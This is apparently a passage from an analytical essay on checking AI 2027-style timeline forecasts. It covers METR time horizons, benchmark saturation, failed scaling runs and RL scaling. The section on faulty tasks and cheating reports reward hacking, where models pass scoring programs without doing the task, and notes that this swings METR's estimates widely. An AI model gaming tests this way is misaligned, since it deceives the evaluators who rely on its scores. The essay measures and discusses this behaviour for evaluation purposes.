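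*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and concluded that reality was about one month behind the scenario. Covering five months of the scenario in six is a pace of 83%. That is better than 65% but still slower than forecast, and these were the easiest predictions to verify.

FutureSearch, a forecasting group that contributed to the scenario's timeline work, asked whether companies were making the effort the scenario requires. Its October 2025 review, partly reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *AI 2027, 6 Months Later*, found that only Anthropic was focusing heavily on using coding agents to speed up its own research. METR has since reported a large speed-up there. FutureSearch's question was a useful early test, though a fast outcome needs only one company to make that effort.

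In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up progress by as much as the scenario predicted for five months later. The scenario's pace score of 65% in early 2026 did not predict this. Projecting that score forward in a straight line would have moved forecast dates the wrong way, because it covered the early part of the scenario, which has the least feedback. When the authors published the score, they wrote that the evidence at the end of 2026 would probably not settle whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

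Good benchmark results don't settle whether a short forecast is right either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But some people have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability. They can predict high scores too, so those scores wouldn't count against their timelines.

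### Escape clauses

Lifland and colleagues' forecast of an SAR in 2027 applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. A forecast with that condition should state how long a pause would have to be to count and how likely the forecaster thinks one is. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of an SAR in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule 2027 out, their overall probability for 2027 is 42%. Readers can judge the forecast by that number whether or not companies slow down.

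Definitions and thresholds can also change. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder required from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimated four months per doubling, which is roughly a third of the shift in his median. A reader who follows only METR's trend could therefore see it match every prediction while the forecast date moved by half a year.

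The group's switch in August from time horizons to coding uplift also made its older markers harder to use. Keeping pace with *AI 2027* had meant reaching an 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 of about three working weeks in the original model and about a year in the newer one. Forecasters who change methods should keep reporting the old measure for a while, so that its predictions can still be checked when they come due.

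Companies may also have systems they have not released. Greenblatt noted that Anthropic never promised to release powerful AI by early 2027, only that it would exist. He expected strong public evidence soon after, from either a release or disclosure. According to Zvi, including Anthropic's internal models raised the estimated pace of progress from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9, while with public models alone one could still argue for a single jump rather than a faster trend. But hidden models should not excuse a lack of public evidence indefinitely, so a forecaster who believes a milestone was reached in secret in March should say by which month outsiders ought to see signs of it.

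The redactions in METR's report also weaken the forecast, because readers can't check the redacted parts to refute a forecaster who relies on them. The case for 2027 therefore has to get most of its support from evidence published later. Ajeya Cotra of METR told Mother Jones that the debate urgently needs much more concrete evidence.

### What should be visible by spring and summer 2027

Lifland and colleagues reached 2027 by several methods, which can be shown wrong at different times. Their full model, filtered to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027 for an SAR. Extending the growth in research taste in a straight line gives July or September. Anthropic's published shares of automated work point to late 2027, and the growth in self-reported uplift points to mid-2028. If March 2027 arrives with no sign of an SAR, half of the first method's probability will have fallen on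 dates already past, and its forecast should move later. The last method could still be right at the end of 2027. Lifland and colleagues should say now how much weight each method carries. Otherwise, when one misses, they could simply switch to the next.

The most useful public number may be the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that a similar score for Anthropic's models was rising by about 29 points a year, up from about 15, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. The public index stood at 174 in November, which provides a baseline for comparison.

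| Sign | If an SAR is on course for 2027 | If the recent pace was temporary |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index at the end of May | About 190 | About 182 |
| Epoch's index at the end of August | About 197 | About 186 |
| Coding uplift in company surveys by August | Approaching 20 | Still in single digits |
| Work Anthropic's AI completes with no human involvement | A growing share | Little or none |
| Anthropic's own risk reports | Company says its AI has doubled the pace of progress | Company says it has not |

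The index figures project each rate forward from a single high score, so a result between the projections would be weak evidence for any of them. A company that holds back its best model would also lower the public score.

The risk reports deserve more weight than ordinary company claims. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. It plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely by that point. In August it said it had not reached the threshold, but after METR's investigation Cotra thought it probably had. Declaring the threshold crossed would commit Anthropic to demanding measures, so it would be strong evidence of fast progress. Because those measures also give the company a reason to delay, the lack of a declaration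 would be weaker evidence that progress is slow.

Coding uplift is the sign most closely tied to the forecast. An SAR must also be able to do the coding, so an Automated Coder must come first or at the same time. Suppose a reader gives a 55% chance of an SAR in 2027. They put the chance that reported uplift would still be below 10 in August at 15% if an SAR were coming that year, and at 70% if it were not. Finding uplift below 10 would cut their probability of an SAR in 2027 to about 21%. Steady progress at twice the old rate would be weaker evidence against the forecast, since the straight-line route assumes no more than that.

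## Reading a stalled agent benchmark

Several of the signs to watch in 2027 are benchmark curves. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a model works through step by step with software tools, and its curve goes flat when newer models stop scoring higher. The models may have stopped improving. But the curve also goes flat when the test runs out of hard tasks, contains faults or lacks results for the newest models. Readers can check for those problems fairly cheaply, so it makes sense to do that before concluding that progress has slowed:

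1. Look for tasks that the best models still fail. If few remain, the score can't rise much, however good the next model is.
2. Read some of the failures. Confusing instructions or faulty scoring can make a task impossible to pass.
3. Find out how the evaluator scored cheating.
4. Compare the models on the chart with the models that companies have released.
5. Only then ask whether models have stopped improving, and whether the flat stretch is too long to be noise.

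### Faulty tasks and cheating

SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems on which *AI 2027* made one of its predictions, is the best-known case of a worn-out test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions, which is at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. If those tests reject every correct solution, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most about 84%.

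That ceiling matters for an argument from August 2025. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), Aaron Staley pointed out that scores were well below the *AI 2027* trend. Models still had room to improve, so the shortfall was real evidence. But the predicted 85% was slightly above the ceiling, and a curve that later flattened in the low 80s would have been weak evidence about the models. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which pushes scores up. Nobody can tell from the score alone how much each fault contributes.

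Cheating can distort a curve far more. METR checks its results for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR settles the score. In a June 2026 post about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR put the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and also gave a third value of 71 hours. METR did not consider these figures robust.

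The highest value is about 4.6 doublings above the lowest. At one doubling every four months, the choice of scoring rule shifted the estimate by a year and a half of progress. In May, METR had put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. A reader who saw only the 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol might have concluded that the frontier had stalled. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when judging what a model can be relied on to do, but if newer models cheat more often, the rule can make the trend look flat while ability keeps rising.

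### Models missing from the chart

METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and the group skips some releases. The chart also omits companies' unreleased models. It gained no new model between May 8, 2026, and at least August, and Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 were among those without a measurement. METR's November update found that horizons were still growing quickly, so the gap was not a plateau.

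### Why the top of METR's curve is uncertain

A stall in METR's series would get more attention than most, since the AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The curve that METR fits for each model amounts to a simple rule:

odds of success = (50% horizon ÷ task length)^k

The exponent k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR first measured GPT-5's success rate at 50% on 137-minute tasks and 80% on 25-minute tasks. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which gives a k of about 0.8. The rule predicts a success rate of about 27% on an eight-hour task.

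The estimate is only as reliable as the tasks near the point where the curve crosses 50%. METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. If a model's true success rate on those 31 tasks is 50%, chance alone could move the measured rate by about 18 percentage points either way. With a k of 0.8, that changes the estimated horizon by a factor of about 2.5. METR's upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its estimate.

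The number of different tasks in a benchmark matters more than the number of runs per task. METR runs an agent six times on each task, but on tasks of about GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest. If a model passes nearly all the long tasks, the data can't rule out a horizon many times longer than the estimate. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable for this suite, and in its February progress report described even the expanded version as nearly saturated (METR, 2026).

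The human times are uncertain as well. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could still move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, their times would understate how long those tasks take an ordinary professional, and the true doubling time could differ.

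Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a broader objection. Claims that AI is improving exponentially or stalling need a scale on which each step represents the same gain in ability, and he argues that no benchmark provides one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that METR's scale is uneven. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the relationship is close to linear. The scale could therefore explain a slowdown that occurred as models passed 30-minute horizons, but it is a weaker explanation for a slowdown among models with horizons of several hours.

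### How long a flat stretch has to last

In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 170 to 729. That is about one doubling in each direction, or four months of progress if horizons double every four months. Measuring growth over a flat stretch requires an estimate at each end. If both estimates have 95% intervals this wide and their errors are independent, the uncertainty in the difference is about 1.5 doublings, so horizons could appear flat for about six months while still doubling every four.

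A partial slowdown takes longer to detect than a complete stall. If the doubling time lengthens from four months to eight, the curve falls behind trend half as fast as it would in a stall, and takes a year to fall 1.5 doublings behind. The likelihood ratio for a result d doublings below trend is exp(d² ÷ 2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the measured difference, here about 0.76 doublings. This gives the following ratios for two models released some months apart.

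| Months between models | Horizon has not grown at all | Horizon has grown at half the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 7 | 1.6 |
| 9 | About 80 | 3 |
| 12 | Over 1,000 | 7 |

Three flat months are therefore weak evidence of a slowdown, and six are substantial evidence. From two models, it takes about a year to establish that the pace has halved. Testing several models would shorten these periods, and so would METR's use of largely the same tasks for every model, which cancels some errors. Including ErnestScribbler's extra uncertainty would lengthen the six months to nearly seven, while using the 3.6-month doubling time from the November update would shorten them to just over five.

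The largest ratios in the table are too large to take literally because they leave out the chance that the test is flawed. If there is a 5% chance that the curve would stay flat for a year despite fast progress, because the benchmark is saturated or models are missing from the results, the ratio can't exceed 20 (1/0.05).

Changing a benchmark's tasks can also create or hide a slowdown. When METR expanded its task suite, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. GPT-5 fell short of Greenblatt's prediction on the old suite and beat it on the new one, but neither result came near his threshold for fast progress.

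Forecasters have misread METR's 80% horizon series before. GPT-5's horizon of 25 minutes was only 5 minutes above the previous record. In the thread that tdo started, another commenter called this strong evidence against the curve in *AI 2027*, which showed 4 hours by the end of 2025. He didn't see how any model that year could reach eight times GPT-5's level. But Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the series reached about 4 hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. The *AI 2027* curve was too fast by months, a much smaller error than the GPT-5 result had suggested.

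### METR's November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests of public models. The new results show no stall on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. This fits the earlier data, since starting from 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a 3.6-month doubling time predicts about 32 hours for September 2026, when Astra came out.

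Models did much worse where success is harder to check. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so fast gains in coding may not carry over to choosing a research direction. Epoch AI had found the same pattern in its own data, with faster progress concentrated in programming and mathematics benchmarks. It saw no comparable acceleration on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data, too little to say much about whether the trend had changed.

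High benchmark scores don't guarantee acceptable work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The six included the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam's comparison with company data is the strongest current argument that benchmark curves overstate progress. He puts the horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates that convert Epoch index scores into METR horizons give roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. Google has published figures for only one period, so its growth can't be calculated.

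Part of the gap was expected. METR times people who are new to a task, as a freelancer would be, and Naam reports an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. A full tenfold correction would leave a gap of only three to four times. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam's figures are strong evidence against reading a METR horizon as the length of real task that AI can take over, but weaker evidence against METR's claim about how fast ability is growing on its own tasks.

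A constant gap between horizons on benchmarks and on real work would delay a milestone by a limited amount. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at the benchmark pace. It matters more whether horizons on real work are growing as fast as those on benchmarks.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that between March and October, success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. If we fit METR's type of curve to each month's two success rates, placing each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is one doubling every five months, not far from the benchmark pace.

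On the same two curves, the 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes, a doubling time of about 19 months. The October value happens to match Naam's. His pessimism and OpenAI's optimism are therefore compatible, because agents can now complete much longer tasks about half the time, but the tasks they complete reliably are barely longer. The two horizons have grown at similar rates on METR's benchmark, so the difference here needs explaining.

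One explanation is that AI is still unreliable even on short tasks, and whether that sets a lasting limit is a separate question. Another is that some of the work researchers hand over is impossible because the request is ambiguous or a tool is broken. No model could reach 80% on a set of tasks if a quarter of them were impossible. Naam's adjusted OpenAI figure allows for this, and he reports that the uncertainty changes none of his overall conclusions much. Removing a fixed share of impossible tasks before drawing the curves shows how much depends on it:

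| Assumed share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 1 in 10 | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 1 in 5 | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

Naam's conclusion about the size of the gap holds up under this test, since even 44 minutes is only about a twelfth of the benchmark-based estimate. His conclusion about growth is less certain because these calculations use only four published percentages and extend the curves to tasks much shorter than those the percentages cover. Rounding alone could put the October value in the first row anywhere from about 13 to 20 minutes.

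OpenAI's improvement is hard to interpret because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, as the company warned, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Success rates range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If staff learned to delegate mainly what agents do well, the average success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

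That effect would have to be very large to explain the whole improvement. If agents had not improved and the only change was a move from serving code to monitoring, monitoring would have had to grow from 0% to 39% of delegated tasks to raise the average from 25% to 46%. The same shift would also have had to nearly triple success on the longer tasks. Changes in what people delegate can also hide progress. The agents' working time per researcher grew elevenfold, and people who use agents that much more have probably begun to give them less suitable work, which would lower the success rate.

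"Success" also needs a strict reading, because apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But a month later, OpenAI's agents were still failing about two-thirds of ordinary tasks of four to eight hours.

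The growth rate makes a large difference to a forecast. If a forecast requires 80% success on real tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, getting there from 16 minutes requires a little over seven doublings, which would take about two and a half years at the benchmark pace and more than eleven at the 19-month pace. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing monthly success rates for each type of task, along with the share of tasks that people also failed to complete.

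Until it does, the data modestly favor slower progress. A likelihood ratio of about 1.5 seems reasonable, which would raise a reader's probability of slow progress from 50% to 60%. A forecaster who assumed that METR's horizons describe ordinary research work should update further toward later dates. Lifland and colleagues would have less reason to, because they switched in August from time horizons to coding uplift.

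## Judging a disappointing training run

A disappointing training run is more direct evidence than a flat benchmark curve, because it can help show whether more computing power still makes models more capable. A flat curve doesn't show how much computing power went into the models. A scaling run has failed if it used far more computing power than earlier runs but otherwise the same methods, and the model improved much less than the extra computing power should have made possible. Most runs that commentators have called failures don't fit this definition, because the method also changed or the run wasn't larger.

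### How much improvement to expect

Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, then shapes how it answers and reasons. Scaling laws were first worked out for pretraining. They relate the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to the computing power used:

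loss above the floor = constant × (computing power)^−b

The floor is the loss that no model could remove, since text is never fully predictable. The exponent b is small. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times the computing power cuts the loss above the floor by about 11%, and a second 11% cut takes a hundred times the original computing power. Doubling the computing power cuts it by about 3%, which users would hardly notice.

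Lower loss translates only loosely into useful abilities, so past generations are a better guide to what a new model should be able to do. Each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as the one before. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much as GPT-4, which makes it half a generation, since two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one. Amodei has called scaling laws "empirical regularities" that he would bet on but isn't certain of, according to Simon Willison's Weblog (2024).

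### The late-2024 reports

In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that three leading companies were getting less from their larger models than they had hoped. According to the article, which NDTV carried as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, OpenAI's next model, Orion, coded poorly, a coming Gemini model fell short of Google's internal expectations, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late. The article attributed these problems to a shortage of new, high-quality human text, and two people said Orion had also had too little code to learn from.

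Commentators took this as a general limit. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quoted OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

The reports were partly right about pretraining but wrong about AI progress. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) found that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Companies got their gains from reinforcement learning and better methods instead. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd scored his own predictions and found many too slow, partly because in early 2025 he had set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and the faster trend held.

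Pretraining also recovered at one of the three companies. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, its research vice president Oriol Vinyals credited the gain over Gemini 2.5 to better pretraining and post-training, and said it was as big as any Google had seen, according to Tomasz Tunguz's *Gemini 3 proves pretraining scaling laws intact*. Vinyals had an interest in saying so, but a pretraining limit common to all three companies should have prevented such a gain.

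### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it the company's largest model and a step forward in scaling up pretraining. Its system card, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet*, said it was "not a frontier model". In the launch video's comparisons, GPT-4.5 did worse than o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model about 50 times cheaper. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* concluded that scaling pretraining alone would not bring the same breakthroughs as reasoning models.

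*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, has the best test of whether GPT-4.5 really fell short. tmychow fitted benchmark scores to pretraining compute across eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them all within eight months, so their methods were similar and they differed mainly in size. When tmychow extended the line to GPT-4.5, the model landed on or above it. GPT-4.5 felt like a letdown mostly because OpenAI had released many improved models since GPT-4, so users compared it with those.

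A commenter on the essay pointed out a weakness in that result. Post-training had improved since Llama 3 and may have targeted the benchmarks, which would raise GPT-4.5's scores and could hide weaker gains from pretraining. Only comparing the models before post-training could settle this, and OpenAI hasn't released its models in that form. In *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead*, a commenter preferred to compare GPT-4.5 with recent small models such as Kimi K2, which used 100 to 200 times less pretraining compute. This removes most of the age difference, but the developers' methods still differ.

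### Llama 4 Behemoth and GPT-5

Meta delayed Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model, in 2025. Epoch AI notes that Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute without clearly beating the best rival models on benchmarks. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University suggested that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result. These cases show that size doesn't make up for weaker methods, but a test of scaling would also need to know what the same companies would have got from a smaller run.

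Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, so it wasn't a scaling run. Reasoning techniques had made post-training so productive that OpenAI could cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the new post-training matched the performance of $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the old post-training. Meanwhile, OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

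Many people nevertheless read GPT-5 as a sign that progress was ending. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* described officials in Washington quickly deciding that the model had failed and that AGI was no longer a worry. Greenblatt updated more carefully, lengthening his timeline modestly based on the pace of the whole year. Over the next 15 months, the top score on Epoch AI's index rose from GPT-5's 150 to 174. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

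This record gives a rough rate of disappointments when progress is fast. There were five in the two years to November 2026: the late-2024 reports (counted as one), GPT-4.5, Behemoth, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any six months is about 71%. So even if slow progress made a disappointment certain, hearing of one in the past six months would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. Any stronger evidence has to come from the details of the disappointment.

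### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | What outsiders can look for | What it means for a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering failure | Restarts, hardware trouble; a rival succeeds at a similar size | A delay of months, mostly for one company |
| Money moved to another training method | A smaller final run while total research spending rises | Little, until the other method also runs short |
| Serving cost | High prices, slow answers, early withdrawal | Little about ability, more about how soon people can use it widely |
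| True limit | A much larger run with the same recipe lands well below trend, and a retry does too | Later dates, unless another method takes over |

GPT-4.5 shows signs of the first three. Glenn K. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the team had to train across several clusters because no single one had enough compute. It also lists a price 15 times GPT-4o's for input and ten times for output. OpenAI announced within two months that it would withdraw the model. Sceptics of larger runs can fairly reply that being too expensive to serve is also a limit. But that limit is economic and loosens as chips get cheaper, unlike a limit on what larger runs can achieve.

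Epoch AI thought serving cost was a possible reason for GPT-5's size too, but doubted that it mattered much, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then taught a smaller, cheaper one to imitate it. Epoch thought lack of time mattered more, because Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding, and post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken experiments and data that OpenAI didn't have.

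It also matters whether the company had enough chips to attempt the run. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, at the start of 2025. Another hundredfold increase in training compute over GPT-4 would have used around half of them for three months, while the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments.

### Whether reinforcement learning will run short

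Reinforcement learning (RL) kept AI progress going when pretraining slowed, so a forecast of fast progress depends on RL continuing to work. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that it won't keep working for long. He compared using more compute for RL training with using more for inference, which is when a model answers.

Ord's evidence came mainly from two graphs of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. A hundred times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL slope was roughly half as steep, so he concluded that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute, or 10,000 times more, to match the gain from 100 times more inference.

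Ord then converted this into GPT generations, each of which used about 100 times more training compute than the last. Two estimates suggested that matching one generation's gain takes about 1,000 times more inference. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, it would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute. Ord applied this to Grok 4, which xAI had trained on 200,000 GPUs. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* quotes his calculation that another such gain would need five new data centers for every GPU in the existing one, and five years of the world's electricity.

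Ord explains in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL delivered such large gains in 2025 because it started from a very low base. Using ten times as much RL raises the total training cost by only 9% when RL is 1% of that cost, but makes the total 5.5 times as large when RL is half. Epoch AI cited an estimate that companies could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, spending of $2 million would reach $2 billion within a year, and Epoch AI doubted in September 2025 that the growth could last much longer than that.

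Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agreed that on tasks a model can already solve, more inference often gives a better return than more RL. It also agreed that RL gains come largely from longer chains of reasoning, which cost money every time the model is used. But it disputed how large and lasting the problem is.

One objection was that the data are thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, so Ord had to read the slopes from a few points, and his estimate is sensitive to those slopes. The quoted scores, taken at face value, put the RL slope at 55% of the inference slope, which gives about 4,300 times rather than 10,000.

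Epoch AI gave more weight to improvements in RL methods, citing a paper in which a better recipe had more than twice the slope of a common one, GRPO. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases in compute, so Ord's 1,000,000 would fall to 1,000. The experiments were much smaller than o1's training, so the improvement may not carry over. Leon Ericsson's *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a commentary on that paper, called it the first sane, structured attempt to study how RL scales. That the research is so new is a reason to distrust confident numbers on either side.

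Falling prices weaken the worry about inference. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens (the chunks of text a model writes) to score about 27% on FrontierMath, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million to reach that score in December. GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold over those eight months. Epoch AI warned that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models, and that models below a certain size probably can't be capable agents.

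Larger pretraining runs could help as well. According to the essay on GPT-4.5, RL works much better on a model with more pretraining, and such a model needs fewer tokens to reach an answer. If so, Ord's estimate for RL alone is too pessimistic about combining RL with more pretraining.

The million-fold figure is too unreliable to use in a forecast, but the low-base argument is sound. If RL compute could grow only as fast as newly added AI capacity, about 2.5 times a year, a tenfold increase would take two and a half years instead of four months. Fast progress up to November 2026 doesn't refute Ord, because much of it may have come while RL budgets were still catching up. The coming year is a better test, and a marked slowdown in mathematics and coding, where RL works best, would be strong evidence for his view.

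### Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google showed Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised it for June, but never released it. Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the model was weak at coding. Google added more programming examples to its training data in late June, got less improvement than it expected, and restarted training. Google said only that it was testing the model with partners.

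Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, blamed the loss of most of Google's best RL researchers and a decision to sell computing power to rivals. They put Google's odds of regaining the lead at zero. Google still released other models, however. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) raised the possibility that Google's smaller Flash models are easier to improve with AI agents than its larger ones.

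None of these accounts gives the compute behind 3.5 Pro, so nobody outside Google can call it a failed scaling run. What Google did next counts against a limit. On September 30 it announced Gemini 4 Argon, which a spokesperson described as larger than the Pro models, according to Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026). Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reported that it matched GPT-6 Astra on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A company that had found no benefit in size would be unlikely to build a bigger model next. (Shelving a model for safety reasons, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, is no evidence about scaling either way.)

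### The evidence that would count most

The strongest sign of a technical limit would be two or more companies reporting that a much larger run did not perform correspondingly better than a smaller one with the same data quality and post-training. The 2024 reports named three companies but did not give the size of the runs or compare runs that used the same methods.

Suppose bugs or bad data give a company a 15% chance of a disappointing run if scaling still works, and the chance is 70% if it doesn't. One report of such a run then has a likelihood ratio of 4.7, and two independent reports have a combined ratio of about 22. But companies hire from each other and train on the same public text. If one company's failure raises the chance of another's to 40% even when scaling works, the combined ratio is only about 8. The reports would move a forecast date even less if RL were still improving.

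Opportunities for this test are rare. You (2025) estimated that the next hundredfold step beyond GPT-4 wouldn't come until 2027. A company whose run failed would also have little reason to announce it. Alphabet's shares, for example, fell about 4% on news that Gemini 3.5 Pro was delayed.

Failures are also easy to hide. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so an abandoned run can go unnoticed among them. Labs can also rename a disappointing model, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably meant to be GPT-5. Anthropic removed Claude 3.5 Opus from its website and called that a marketing decision.

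Silence from the companies is therefore weak evidence that scaling still works. Outsiders can get some evidence from open-weight models, which anyone can download. When a developer trains several sizes of a model with one recipe, as Meta did with Llama 3, outsiders can measure whether the largest still improves on the smaller ones as much as the trend predicts. However, these models are usually smaller than the leading companies' biggest runs.

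## How long a gap between frontier releases must last to matter

A company whose training run fails may release nothing, so outsiders first notice a longer wait for the next record model. But waits of two or three months are normal, and in 2026 some companies also held models back on purpose. To judge a gap, a reader needs to know how long gaps usually last and whether a company is deliberately holding a model back.

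### How long records usually last

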